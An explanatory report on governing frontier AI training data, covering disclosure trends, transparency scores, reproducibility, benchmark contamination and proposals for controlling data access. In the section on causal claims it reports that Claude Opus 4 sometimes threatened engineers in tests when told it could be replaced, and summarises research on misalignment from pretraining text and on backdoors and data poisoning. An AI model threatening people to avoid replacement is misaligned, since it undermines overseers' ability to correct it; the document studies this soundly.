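# Governing the Training Data of Frontier AI Models: Proposals, Reproducibility and Oversight

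## Training data and the parties that handle it

Training data is the text, images, audio, video and computer code from which an AI model learns. A language model starts as a large network of numbers, called parameters or weights, set to random values. During training, software feeds the network pieces of data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error slightly. After trillions of predictions, the weights hold a great deal of information from the data. The choice of data largely determines what the model knows, which languages it handles well and which tasks it can perform. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and their developers publish little about the data they use.

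Training data governance means the rules, practices and technical tools for deciding, recording or checking what data a developer trains a model on. Its supporters have different aims. Authors and publishers want to know whether a developer copied their work, and private individuals want to know whether a model has learned their personal information. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool cares about data quality, including whether the data represent its patients. Scientists need to know whether a high test score reflects skill or memorised answers. A newer aim is safety. In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) argue that control over data could keep models from acquiring dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon, and that policymakers have neglected this use in favour of copyright, privacy and bias. These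 aims can conflict. Publishing a whole dataset would help scientists but expose the people whose details it contains. Hausenloy and colleagues also acknowledge that removing racist text may make a model worse at recognising racism.

### From raw material to finished model

The supply chain starts with producers, including people who post on social media, journalists, video makers, researchers and businesses that maintain websites. Most did not have AI training in mind when they made their material. Aggregators then gather it in bulk. Common Crawl, a non-profit, archives web pages and lets anyone download them. Large technology companies run their own crawlers, which are programs that follow links and copy what they find. Developers also buy data from vendors. Some, such as the picture agencies Shutterstock and Getty Images, license existing collections. Others, such as Scale AI and Surge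 AI, pay people to label or write new material.

The developer's own staff usually clean the data next. They delete duplicates, spam and unwanted content, and decide how much of each kind of text to keep. These decisions can matter as much as the original source. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, point out that naming Common Crawl as a source doesn't reveal which pages a developer selected or how it transformed them. They cite an audit of C4, a cleaned dataset made from Common Crawl, which found that its filters had disproportionately excluded text associated with minority identities. They also cite experiments in which removing duplicates reduced how much text models memorised.

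Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from broad data. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills with smaller, more specialised datasets of example answers written by experts, human ratings of competing answers, and problems that the model attempts repeatedly and is graded on. Finally, evaluators test the model. They include the developer's own teams, outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, academics and government institutes. Their results depend on the earlier stages, because test questions may already be in the training data, and this train-test overlap can inflate a model's score.

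One company can play several of these roles. Google and Meta aggregate data, process it, train models on it and run the services where users produce more of it.

### Why a list of websites is no longer enough

Frontier models are no longer trained only on crawled web pages, so a list of websites and a description of the cleaning would not tell an outsider most of what there is to know about their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Besides crawled pages, OpenAI used non-public data from partners and users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. It also worked with vendors and hired experienced professionals to create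 examples of real office work.

Some training data is synthetic, meaning that an AI model generated it. OpenAI says it generated training data for GPT-6 Astra using GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised models, both its own and third parties'. It used some of these models to produce examples in languages, subjects and formats where specialised data are scarce. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate of a wider shortage, in which developers could exhaust suitable public data between 2026 and 2032.

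Synthetic data make it harder to trace where a model's abilities came from. The text GPT-5.6 generated for its successor depended on what GPT-5.6 had learned, so a complete history of the newer model's data would have to include the older model's data. Synthetic data also raise a safety concern, because developers usually add safeguards late in development. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that an earlier version of a model, without those safeguards, could generate dangerous text for training. Such text would bypass any filter the developer had applied only to the original web pages.

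Data from paid workers raise different questions, about pay, location and working conditions, which a list of web domains would not answer. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite investigative reports about Kenyan annotators who did traumatising work without job security.

### How disclosure has changed

In 2023, Meta's report on its first Llama model named the data sources and the proportion sampled from each. Its later Llama reports described the data more broadly or gave proportions by category. Islam and Zaman looked for the same pattern across 17 model families, scoring 41 models or groups of models on 24 yes-or-no criteria for pre-training disclosure. Llama's score fell from 10 points to 6, then rose to 8. The partial recovery came from better accounts of data processing and computing hardware, while the score for data acquisition fell from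 two points to one and then to zero. Across 24 comparisons between neighbouring releases, scores fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Developers lost credit on a criterion 38 times and gained it 28 times.

These figures suggest a lack of progress more than a collapse, and they cover only models whose weights can be downloaded. Developers who release weights seldom release the data too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source. The exceptions are mostly outside the frontier. Islam and Zaman counted 14 entries whose developers had released training code and enough information about the data for others to replicate it. These include the OLMo models.

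Developers of closed frontier models publish less about their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) records that OpenAI described GPT-5's data in one sentence, which mentioned public internet data, data from partners, and data from users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI repeated that list for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the newer model, omits the list and says only that the datasets were "diverse" and that OpenAI filtered them. Anthropic described the data behind Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a "proprietary mix" of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. OpenAI published a longer summary for GPT-6 Astra because European Union law requires a public summary, and the only dataset it names is Common Crawl.

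The broadest measurement comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. For the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 20 of them about data:

- Twelve concern acquisition. They ask for the five largest sources of each kind of data (public, licensed, user, human-made and synthetic), the crawler's name and opt-out method, whether users receive notice, and how the company pays and instructs workers.
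- Three concern processing: what the company did to the data, why, and by what technique.
- Five concern properties: size, languages, subject areas, whether any outsider has direct access, and whether the description would let an outsider replicate the dataset.

The team published separate results for acquisition and properties.

| Company | Model | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|
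| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 58% | 40% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 17% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 0% | 0% |
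| xAI | Grok 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 31% | 15% |

Eight of the 13 companies disclosed none of the five basic dataset properties, such as size. Only IBM named its licensed sources, and no company adequately reported train-test overlap. A company could get a full score without disclosing all its sources, because the indicators on sources cover only the five largest of each kind.

The average score over all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, probably in part because the questions were harder. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and deliberately tightened several. Fewer companies also took part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

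### Why developers keep their data secret

Developers treat data as a competitive asset. Their selection of sources, cleaning methods and instructions for generating synthetic examples take money and experimentation to develop, and a rival could copy them from a good description. Open Future, a European think tank, argues that all the major developers pre-train on essentially the same corpus, whatever public data they can reach, and that proper summaries of training data would reveal no meaningful trade secrets. This is plausible for crawled web pages but much less convincing for synthetic data and commissioned expert work, where developers have more room to differ.

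Developers also have a legal motive to keep their training data secret. A developer that names a collection of books gives the copyright holders evidence they could use against it. Anthropic settled one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. Shen and colleagues argue that where the penalty for not disclosing is small, a developer may rationally break a disclosure rule to avoid greater liability under copyright or privacy law.

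Some companies, including Anthropic and Google, have also cited security. Attackers can plant harmful material on public pages that crawlers are known to copy, a technique called data poisoning, and an exact list of sources would show them which pages to target. This is a reason to withhold details of individual sources, but it does little to explain why a company would withhold the size of its dataset or the mix of languages.

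IBM's perfect score on data shows that none of these pressures makes silence inevitable, and Wan and colleagues conclude that organisational choice is a core factor. IBM's example is limited, because the company sells mainly to other businesses and put the total cost of an 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, while a frontier developer has more to lose, both to rivals and in court.

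### Reproducibility, verification and oversight

Many developers do not disclose what they do to keep unsuitable material out of their training data. *MÖVE* (2026), a study of language models for the German public sector, found no information on such measures for 51.3% of the 39 models it covered. Suppose a developer does announce that it removed instructions for making biological weapons from its new model's training data. An outsider could respond in several ways, and each requires something different.

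A scientist might ask whether the filtering works and whether the finding is reproducible, meaning that independent researchers can repeat the study and get the same result. Another team would apply the same filter to the same kind of data, train a comparable model, and check for the same loss of dangerous knowledge. They would need the data or a close equivalent, the filter, the settings, and enough computing power to train again.

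Verification means establishing that a specific claim about a model or its training is true. It does not require retraining the model or seeing the underlying data. A customer or a foreign government might care only whether the claim is true of that particular model. An inspector could verify it confidentially, and in principle a mathematical proof could verify it without an inspector.

A regulator also wants to know who decided what counted as dangerous, and whether staff warned that the filter missed documents in other languages and managers released the model anyway. Oversight is the ability of an authority or auditor to examine a developer's conduct and act on what it finds. It requires information, legal powers and people competent to use those powers.

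One of these can succeed without the others. A developer could publish a filter and a demonstration dataset that let any university repeat the experiment, yet never have used the filter on its commercial model's training data. An inspector could confirm that the filter ran exactly as described, even if it caught only half of the dangerous text. A regulator with the power to order a model off the market may have no technical way to check whether the original statement was true.

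### Four degrees of openness

What outsiders can do depends on how much of the training data the developer opens to them. Shen and colleagues distinguish four degrees of openness, and different aims of data governance require different degrees.

Documentation describes the data's sources, size, processing and licences, and the people who labelled it. In the weapons example, it would be a written account of the filter. An outsider with only the finished model will find such an account extremely hard to check, because a model can retain a document without ever reproducing it on request.

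Membership access gives yes-or-no answers on whether a particular item is in the dataset. A biologist could submit a hundred hazardous papers and learn whether any remained in the dataset after filtering. The answers would cover only the papers submitted, and the search might miss a lightly reworded copy. Someone with access to the data would also have to confirm that the answers were honest.

Subset access provides access to part of the data. A random sample is good for assessing common material but is likely to miss rare material. If one document in a million contains weapons instructions, a random sample of 10,000 documents has about a 1% chance of including at least one.

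With full access, an auditor can search the entire dataset. Shen and colleagues note that the auditor still needs to check whether the developer trained on the data it disclosed, and whether it disclosed all the data it trained on. They regard the second as very difficult to establish unless the auditor already knows which missing items to test for. A claim that material was removed depends on complete disclosure, since a developer could let auditors inspect a clean dataset but have trained the model on other files as well.

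## What independent scientific checking needs from training data

Full access to a model's training data would not be enough for a scientist to repeat the training run exactly. Two teams can train on the same documents and end up with different models because they presented the documents in a different order or their chips rounded numbers differently. Few checks need an exact repeat, which would require everything else that went into the model as well as the data.

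### Repeating a training run exactly

An exact repeat yields the same weights as the original run, down to the last digit. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a small language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could rerun any step of its pre-training and get an identical result. Such a repeat requires:

- The data. Gensyn combined four public datasets containing 332 million documents.
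- The filters and cleaning code, if the developer releases only the raw sources. From one collection, Gensyn kept only web pages with an educational score of at least 3, about a quarter of the total. A different threshold would have produced a different dataset.
- The mixing proportions. Two thirds of the OPEN-1B mix is general web text, 13% educational web pages, 12% code, and 8% science and mathematics.
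- The order of the documents. Ordinary data-loading software changes the order when the number of chips changes, so Gensyn wrote software that fixes one sequence for any number of chips.
- The training code and settings, such as the model's size and how far each step moves the weights.
- The random seeds, which are the starting numbers from which software generates the initial weights and shuffles the documents.
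- Arithmetic that gives the same answer on every machine.
- Enough computing power to do it all again.

Identical arithmetic is hard to achieve because computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Training involves vast numbers of such sums. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip used for most AI training, splits each sum among thousands of parallel units. Different chips split it differently, which can produce different results, and these differences carry over into every later step.

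Most training software has a deterministic mode, but it guarantees the same result only on the same machine. Gensyn's library adds numbers in one fixed order on all hardware and treats the very smallest numbers as zero, because Apple's chips do. Different makers' chips produce different random numbers from the same seed, so the library computes each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. An auditor can then replay one training step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with a published fingerprint. Replaying all 80,957 steps on one machine is impractical, so Gensyn wants many auditors to share them. Because the library is proprietary, auditors have to rely on the company's own software for the arithmetic.

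Most scientific work does not require reproducing a model's exact weights. A finding that disappears when the random seed changes is weak, and scientists learn more when a result recurs in models that differ in such details. Exact reproduction is more useful for verification, because it can show that the published data and code produced a particular model.

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a small study comparing language models with brain data, can be repeated at three levels, and only the third requires the training data. Anyone can recompute the published statistics in minutes on an ordinary processor. Anyone with a GPU can rescore the saved models. The third level is retraining a model, which takes 10 to 11 hours plus up to six hours of data preparation, and the result will not match bit for bit on different hardware.

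### Why cost rules out a repeat at the frontier

Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, which has 1.6 billion parameters, on 48 GPUs over 29.5 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, that cost about $68,000. Much of the money went to making the training exactly reproducible. Donaghy and colleagues found that their system ran at about a fifth of the speed of ordinary training software on the same 48 chips, and at less than a sixth when it recorded a fingerprint after every step, as it did in the real run. Gensyn could afford to train on only a tenth as much text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. OPEN-1B averaged 50.1 on ten tasks, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B.

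A larger model costs far more even without this overhead. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at the same hourly price. That figure mostly covers applying a finished recipe and leaves out the research that produced the recipe.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developing a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing and staff. These costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The report calls independent replication prohibitively expensive. Even if a frontier developer published everything on the list above, a university could not afford to repeat the run. Most of the organisations that could are the developer's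 competitors, from which it most wants to keep its data.

Anyone repeating the GPT-6 Astra training run would need either the synthetic text that earlier models generated for it or those models themselves, with their settings and instructions. Rerunning the models might still generate different text.

### Fully open models and partial checks

Scientists can still do a good deal at smaller scale if someone publishes the data. Developers of fully open models release the weights, training data and code, and usually checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Examples include Pythia, Apertus, Marin and the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI. For Olmo 3, the institute released the pre training mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens, the pool of 9 trillion from which it drew them, and the datasets for each later training stage. It also published samples of 150 billion and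 10 billion tokens for researchers with less computing power.

Other teams have built on this material. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a set of experimental language models trained on Olmo 3's pre-training mix. The release includes 386 saved training states and the exact data order, so another team can reconstruct the text used at any training step or resume training from a saved state. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model released with checkpoints from every major stage, including post-training.

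When training data is open, researchers can remove some of it, retrain the model, and see what changes. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, researchers identified sentences that seemed to teach a grammatical rule indirectly. They deleted those sentences and trained new models from scratch, reusing each original model's initial weights, data order and settings. Otherwise, any difference could have come from a new shuffle of the data. They also deleted other groups of sentences as controls. Their statistical test on five models gave a p-value of 1/32, the smallest possible with five models. In the controls, sentences that merely shared words with the test material showed no causal effect.

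Removing documents about a fact from the training data does not always prevent a model from learning it. *Rewriting History* (2025) added or removed documents relevant to particular facts and retrained models. Adding documents tended to help models learn a fact and removing them tended to hinder learning, but some models failed to learn from the added documents and others learned without the removed ones. A search for relevant documents can miss some, and a model may infer a fact from text that never states it.

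Tracing takes less compute because it requires no retraining. A researcher takes something the model wrote and searches the training data for its likely source. Ettinger and colleagues say that outsiders can trace Olmo 3's reasoning back to the training data in this way. A match is a good lead, but it does not show that the model would have behaved differently without the document.

These methods work on models much smaller than frontier models. An effect found at 7 billion parameters may shrink, grow or vanish in a far larger model with different post-training, and outsiders cannot find out which without the developer's help.

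### Checking a benchmark score

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and developers use benchmark scores to show what their models can do. To interpret a score, a scientist needs to know how much of the test was also in the model's training data, which is called train-test overlap. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, identify several ways it arises. Crawlers copy tests that researchers have posted online. Many tests draw on material that was already public, such as Wikipedia. And when evaluators send questions to a company's model, the company may store them and train a later model on them.

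The effect of contamination can be large. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did well on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces and said it had found no contamination. Zhang and colleagues recount that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 but none of a group of more recent ones.

Test designers have some defences, but each is incomplete. They can keep the questions private, though everyone else must then trust that the test is sound. They can write new questions, but these lose their value once a later model trains on them. They can add a canary, a unique string that lets developers find and exclude the test, but people often copy the questions without it. Statistical tests on the finished model can help estimate the test's overlap with the training data, but they have limitations too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should publish overlap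 statistics or the training data whenever they report a score on a public test, much as statisticians publish confidence intervals.

Few developers report how much their training data overlaps with test data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found adequate information for nine of 30 models. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published an analysis of the overlap. Wan and colleagues' 2025 index gave none of 13 companies credit for reporting overlap. In the latest count, Islam and Zaman sampled 41 releases up to August 2026 and found that none reported it.

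The fall from nine to zero exaggerates the decline. Zhang and colleagues gave credit to developers who released their training data, even if they didn't report overlap, because outsiders could then measure it themselves. Islam and Zaman required reporting on all the relevant evaluations, so developers who had measured overlap for only some benchmarks got no credit. Their sample also excludes closed models, for which the 2025 index remains the most recent broad count. Still, almost no one who reads a frontier model's scores can tell how much of the test was in its training data.

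Open data have also allowed researchers to show that the usual way of measuring overlap is too narrow. Developers generally look for exact matches, such as a run of 13 words that appears in both the test and the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They used software that measures similarity of meaning to search all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data, then asked an AI model to judge the closest matches.

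The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76% of the Codeforces problems. Each problem had hundreds of candidate matches, so a judge that wrongly flagged even a few per cent of them would find a "duplicate" for almost every problem. The researchers had a stronger model re-check the flagged pairs, and the figures depend heavily on that second check. Standard cleaning methods removed few of the confirmed duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5% for Codeforces, and all the methods together removed 11% for Codeforces and 0.6% for MBPP.

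The team then measured how such duplicates affect scores. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained the finished model a little further) on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. When they mixed in duplicates at about the rate they had estimated for real training data, four items in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related test of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned the style of the test more than the general skill. That comparison is weak, because Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on the detective puzzles even before the fine-tuning. The researchers also found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so although the experiment shows how contamination could affect a score, it is not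 evidence that Olmo 3's own MuSR score was inflated.

They also found that one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since fixed the error, which got through even though Ettinger and colleagues had taken care over contamination and published their cleaning tools. Similar mistakes at closed developers would be much harder for outsiders to find.

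Scientists can also use open data to test whether contamination explains a particular result. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) tested whether its method of selecting training text scored well only because it favoured pages containing test questions. The researchers searched 630 million rows of a public web corpus, deleted the 0.13% that shared a 13-word sequence with any of 12 benchmarks, reapplied the method, and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model from scratch. They concluded that contamination did not explain the method's advantage. This is strong evidence against exact copying as the explanation, but Spiesberger and colleagues' results suggest that many reworded questions would have survived the deletion.

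### Checking a claim about causes

Developers sometimes say that particular data caused a particular behaviour. In tests before its release in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told it could be replaced. Anthropic later said it believed the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil, as Euronews (2026) reported.

To test this directly, a scientist would need all of Claude's training data, a way to find the relevant text, and the means to retrain the model without that text. Documentation would not be enough. Membership access would also fall short, because the scientist could not know in advance which documents to ask about. Nobody outside Anthropic can count how many such stories were in Claude's training data.

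Outsiders can test whether Anthropic's explanation is plausible. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behaving badly or well. Extra synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave notably more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The experiment makes the explanation more credible by showing that such text can shape a model's behaviour, but it cannot show that the text was the main cause of the behaviour in Claude, whose data and later training were different.

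Researchers who start from an existing model with secret training data may also be unable to confirm which documents it was trained on. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examines models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers wanted to find pre-training documents that strongly activated the internal features linked to this behaviour, but the models' own data were not public, so they searched Olmo 3's instead. They think the two datasets are probably similar because web crawls dominate both, but they do not know whether any document they found was in the original data. They could not afford the direct test, which was to filter out or add such documents and retrain.

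### Checking that a developer applied a safety measure

If a developer says it removed dangerous documents before training, an auditor needs the filter's code, a record of what it removed, and the data that remained. The auditor also needs evidence that the developer trained the model only on those data, which no search of the data can provide.

Gensyn's approach addresses this gap. If an auditor replays a training step with the published data and gets exactly the published result, that step cannot have included an extra document. Donaghy and colleagues argue that the match must be exact because a check that tolerates small numerical differences might miss the few training examples an attacker needs to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Exact replay can also form part of a formal proof of training data, although no one has shown that it is affordable at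 frontier scale.

To study the separate question of whether the filter made the model safer, researchers can train small models on public data with and without the filter.

### The specification gap

Laws on training data seldom distinguish between these needs. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the difference between what a disclosure policy aims to achieve and what it makes developers disclose. For 14 aims, they worked out the minimum disclosure required and how anyone might verify it.

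| Aim | Minimum disclosure | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Know whether the data contain citizens' personal information | Documentation | Regulators may need the dataset, or must rely on complaints |
| Choose products that do not use personal data | Documentation | Users lack the tools to test this fully |
| Find out whether one's own name and likeness are in the data | Membership access | Users can test what the model reveals but cannot rule out use |
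| Ensure diverse data collection | Documentation | Regulators need a higher level of access |
| Ensure data quality | Documentation | Regulators can inspect the processing code |
| Judge whether predictions suit one's own profile | Documentation | Users could check with subset access |
| Ensure that the data are representative | Subset or full access | None given |
| Ensure copyright protection | Membership access | Checking the answers requires the data |
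| Ensure compliance with licences | Documentation | Regulators may rely on complaints from data owners |
| Ensure compliance with other services' terms of use | Documentation | Watermarks in a service's output may reveal copying |
| Ensure that there is no train-test overlap | Documentation | The model's behaviour may expose large omissions |
| Check for particular test questions | Membership access | Checking the answers requires the data |
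| Choose products made with fairly paid labour | Documentation | Consumers cannot verify this |
| Check for forced or child labour | Documentation | Regulators may rely on complaints |

Current disclosure laws, including California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mostly require only documentation. In principle, documentation is enough for ten of the 14 aims. Three others need membership access, the ability to check whether a specific item is in the data, which Shen and colleagues say no current policy mandates. For example, an author who wants to know whether a company trained on her novel learns very little from a statement that the data include copyrighted books. The remaining aim needs a sample or the whole dataset.

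According to the verification column, for most of the ten aims that documentation can serve, an outsider cannot confirm that the documentation is true without seeing the data or waiting for someone to complain. Shen and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require more access, or researchers could find ways to verify claims from less revealing disclosures.

Some of these minimums look too low for scientific purposes. Documentation of a developer's cleaning methods may be enough to show that it looked for test questions, but it would not have revealed the reworded duplicates in Olmo 3. A membership service that matched only exact text would also have missed them. The table also has no row for repeating a training run, testing what caused a behaviour or confirming a safety filter. All three would generally need full access, and the first two also need the means to retrain.

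### Objections to releasing everything

Science has the strongest case for full release, because researchers often do not know what they are looking for until they search. Copyright is the most immediate obstacle. A developer that published its corpus would be distributing other people's books and articles, which carries more legal risk than training on them in private, and its contracts with publishers may forbid it. The Olmo team avoided part of this problem by releasing a corpus under a licence that allows redistribution with attribution, and Gensyn used only code with permissive licences. A frontier developer that did the same would have to train without licensed archives and commissioned expert work, or leave them out of the release. A partial release would still help researchers studying web text, but they could not repeat the training run or search all of the data.

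Privacy is a stronger objection where the data include conversations with users. Even public web pages contain names, addresses and medical details that the people concerned may later want removed, and nobody can take back a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded. Keeping the data secret protects these people only partly, since researchers have recovered personal information from models' outputs, as Islam and Zaman note. But a downloadable dataset would make the same information far easier to find.

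Research on filtering hazardous content is difficult to reproduce safely. To reproduce the effect of a filter for weapons information, another team needs the documents that the filter removed, but publishing them would gather the most dangerous material in one place. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing the same method on a harmless subject, though the result may not carry over to hazardous content.

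The direct cost of hosting the data is small compared with the cost of training, but using the data takes a lot of computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight GPUs to prepare 260 gigabytes of text for their search, and that text included only 1% of the pre-training data. For a frontier developer, the main drawback of releasing the data would be that it helps competitors.

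These objections apply only weakly to publishing train-test overlap. A developer can report the share of each test that it found in its data, and how it searched, without releasing a single document. It could also count reworded duplicates, which would take more work but wouldn't reveal any more of the data. For causal claims, the developer could run the removal experiment on a smaller model and publish the results, along with a version that others can repeat on public data. Checking a safety measure on the real model requires the real data, but a few auditors with secure access could do that without a public release.

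## Proposals to control who can obtain and use training data

Releasing training data helps scientists, but some of it could also help people build dangerous models, so several proposals would restrict who can obtain certain data. The broadest is "frontier data governance", a framework that Hausenloy and colleagues published in December 2024. Most policy for frontier models at the time relied on controlling computing power or testing finished models. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that governing data would be a useful addition to these methods because regulators can act on data before a model learns anything harmful.

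They see control of data as a way to limit dangerous capabilities and possibly also to slow growth, since larger models need more data and good public data is scarce. A government that controlled access to data could slow development until society was ready for it. But none of their five central proposals caps how much data a developer may use, so the framework does much more to limit dangerous capabilities than to slow growth.

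Hausenloy and colleagues first survey ten mechanisms that already have some use or research behind them. Only some of these control access to data.

| Mechanism | Who would act | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on fine-tuning | Developers | Stop customers from retraining a model for harmful uses |
| Limits on dangerous datasets | Collectors, processors, vendors | Require licences, background checks or payment |
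| Watermarks in outputs | Developers | Trace harmful content to the model that produced it |
| Source attribution by crawlers | Aggregators | Trace harmful data to its origin |
| Audits of retrieved data | Developers | Catch harmful material that a model looks up while answering |
| Volunteer classification | Aggregators, vendors, processors | Label samples as safe or unsafe, then train software on the labels |
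| Input and output classifiers | Developers | Block common attacks |
| Extra weight for beneficial data | Everyone in the supply chain | Steer models towards better behaviour |
| Updated privacy law | Regulators, evaluators | Cover synthetic data |
| Proof of training data | Developers, regulators | Confirm which datasets produced a model |

They then propose five measures they consider underexplored: canaries in hazardous documents, mandatory filtering, reporting of datasets to a government auditor, security for datasets and the algorithms that generate them, and identity checks on data vendors' customers. The last two restrict who can obtain data.

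### Five properties that make data hard to control

According to Hausenloy and colleagues, any attempt to govern data has to deal with five of its properties:

- Data is non-rival. One developer's use of a dataset leaves just as much of it for everyone else.
- It is often non-excludable. Once a document is online, its owner has trouble keeping anyone from using it.
- It is easy to copy. A perfect copy costs almost nothing, so a single leak can spread beyond recall.
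- It is open to poisoning, because crawlers collect pages that anyone can create.
- It is easy to hide. A dataset fits on ordinary hard drives, and its owner can encrypt it or send it through covert channels.

They match each of their five measures to one of these properties, but a measure that addresses one property can still fail because of another.

### Customer identity checks by data vendors

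Banks have to verify who their customers are, to prevent fraud and money laundering. Hausenloy and colleagues want similar "know your customer" rules for companies that sell training data, because developers can now buy immense datasets in private deals that nobody outside can trace. The check would work as follows:

1. A regulator assesses the risks and sets thresholds for the amount or type of data.
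2. A customer whose purchase crosses a threshold provides identification.
3. The vendor verifies it through an independent source.
4. The vendor keeps a secure record of the customer and the transaction.
5. For certain datasets, the vendor tells the government who asked for them.

Recording who buys each dataset makes secret purchases harder. The record doesn't cover data that anyone can download for free, such as Common Crawl's archive, or copies that a buyer passes on after the sale. A buyer could also split a large order among several vendors, and a threshold based only on size would miss a small but hazardous dataset.

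The US government adopted a comparable check for synthetic DNA on November 5, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that recipients of federal life-science funding must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers, which verify both the customer and the sequences ordered. The policy makes suppliers and customers responsible, not necessarily the developers of AI design tools. Identity checks suit DNA better than data, because files can be copied without the equipment and skill needed to copy a DNA molecule.

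Identity checks would be a minor burden for scientists. A university laboratory would have to prove its identity before a large purchase. Vendors' sales records could help auditors find undisclosed data, because auditors could compare them with the developer's list and ask about any purchases missing from it. The records would not show whether the developer trained a model on the data it bought.

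### Security for datasets and data-generating algorithms

AI companies already take precautions against the theft of model weights. Hausenloy and colleagues would require the same protection for pre-training data, post-training data and the algorithms that generate synthetic data. Someone who stole the pre-training data could build a model of similar ability. Stolen post-training data could help an adversary improve its own model or find ways to make someone else's model misbehave.

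Under this proposal, a developer would encrypt its training data, process it in secure computing environments, limit which employees could open it, and submit to security audits. It could also watermark datasets so that investigators could trace a leaked copy. Regulators would make these measures compulsory, although developers already have a commercial reason to adopt many of them.

Securing training data works only while the data is secret, so it cannot protect web pages that anyone can crawl. Even when the data is kept secret, outsiders can extract some of the text by querying the trained model. Hausenloy and colleagues know of few, if any, widely recognised defences against this. They suggest monitoring a model's outputs or limiting their volume, but call these ideas speculative.

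Their timetable is also questionable. They would introduce canaries first, then reporting and identity checks, and finally filtering and security "if necessary". Security would be more useful at the start, since nobody can take back a stolen dataset.

Tighter security would make independent checking harder by default, because it would also keep outside researchers from seeing the data. However, secure systems normally log who opened or changed a file, and an auditor could use those logs to establish which version of a dataset existed when training began and whether anyone altered it afterwards.

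### Testing the five measures

| Measure | Property it targets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries | Easy to copy | People can copy the text without the marker |
| Mandatory filtering | Open to poisoning | The removed material remains available to others |
| Reporting to government | Non-excludable | A developer can leave a dataset out of its report |
| Dataset security | Non-rival | Public data needs no theft |
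| Customer identity checks | Easy to hide | Free downloads and private copying leave no sales record |

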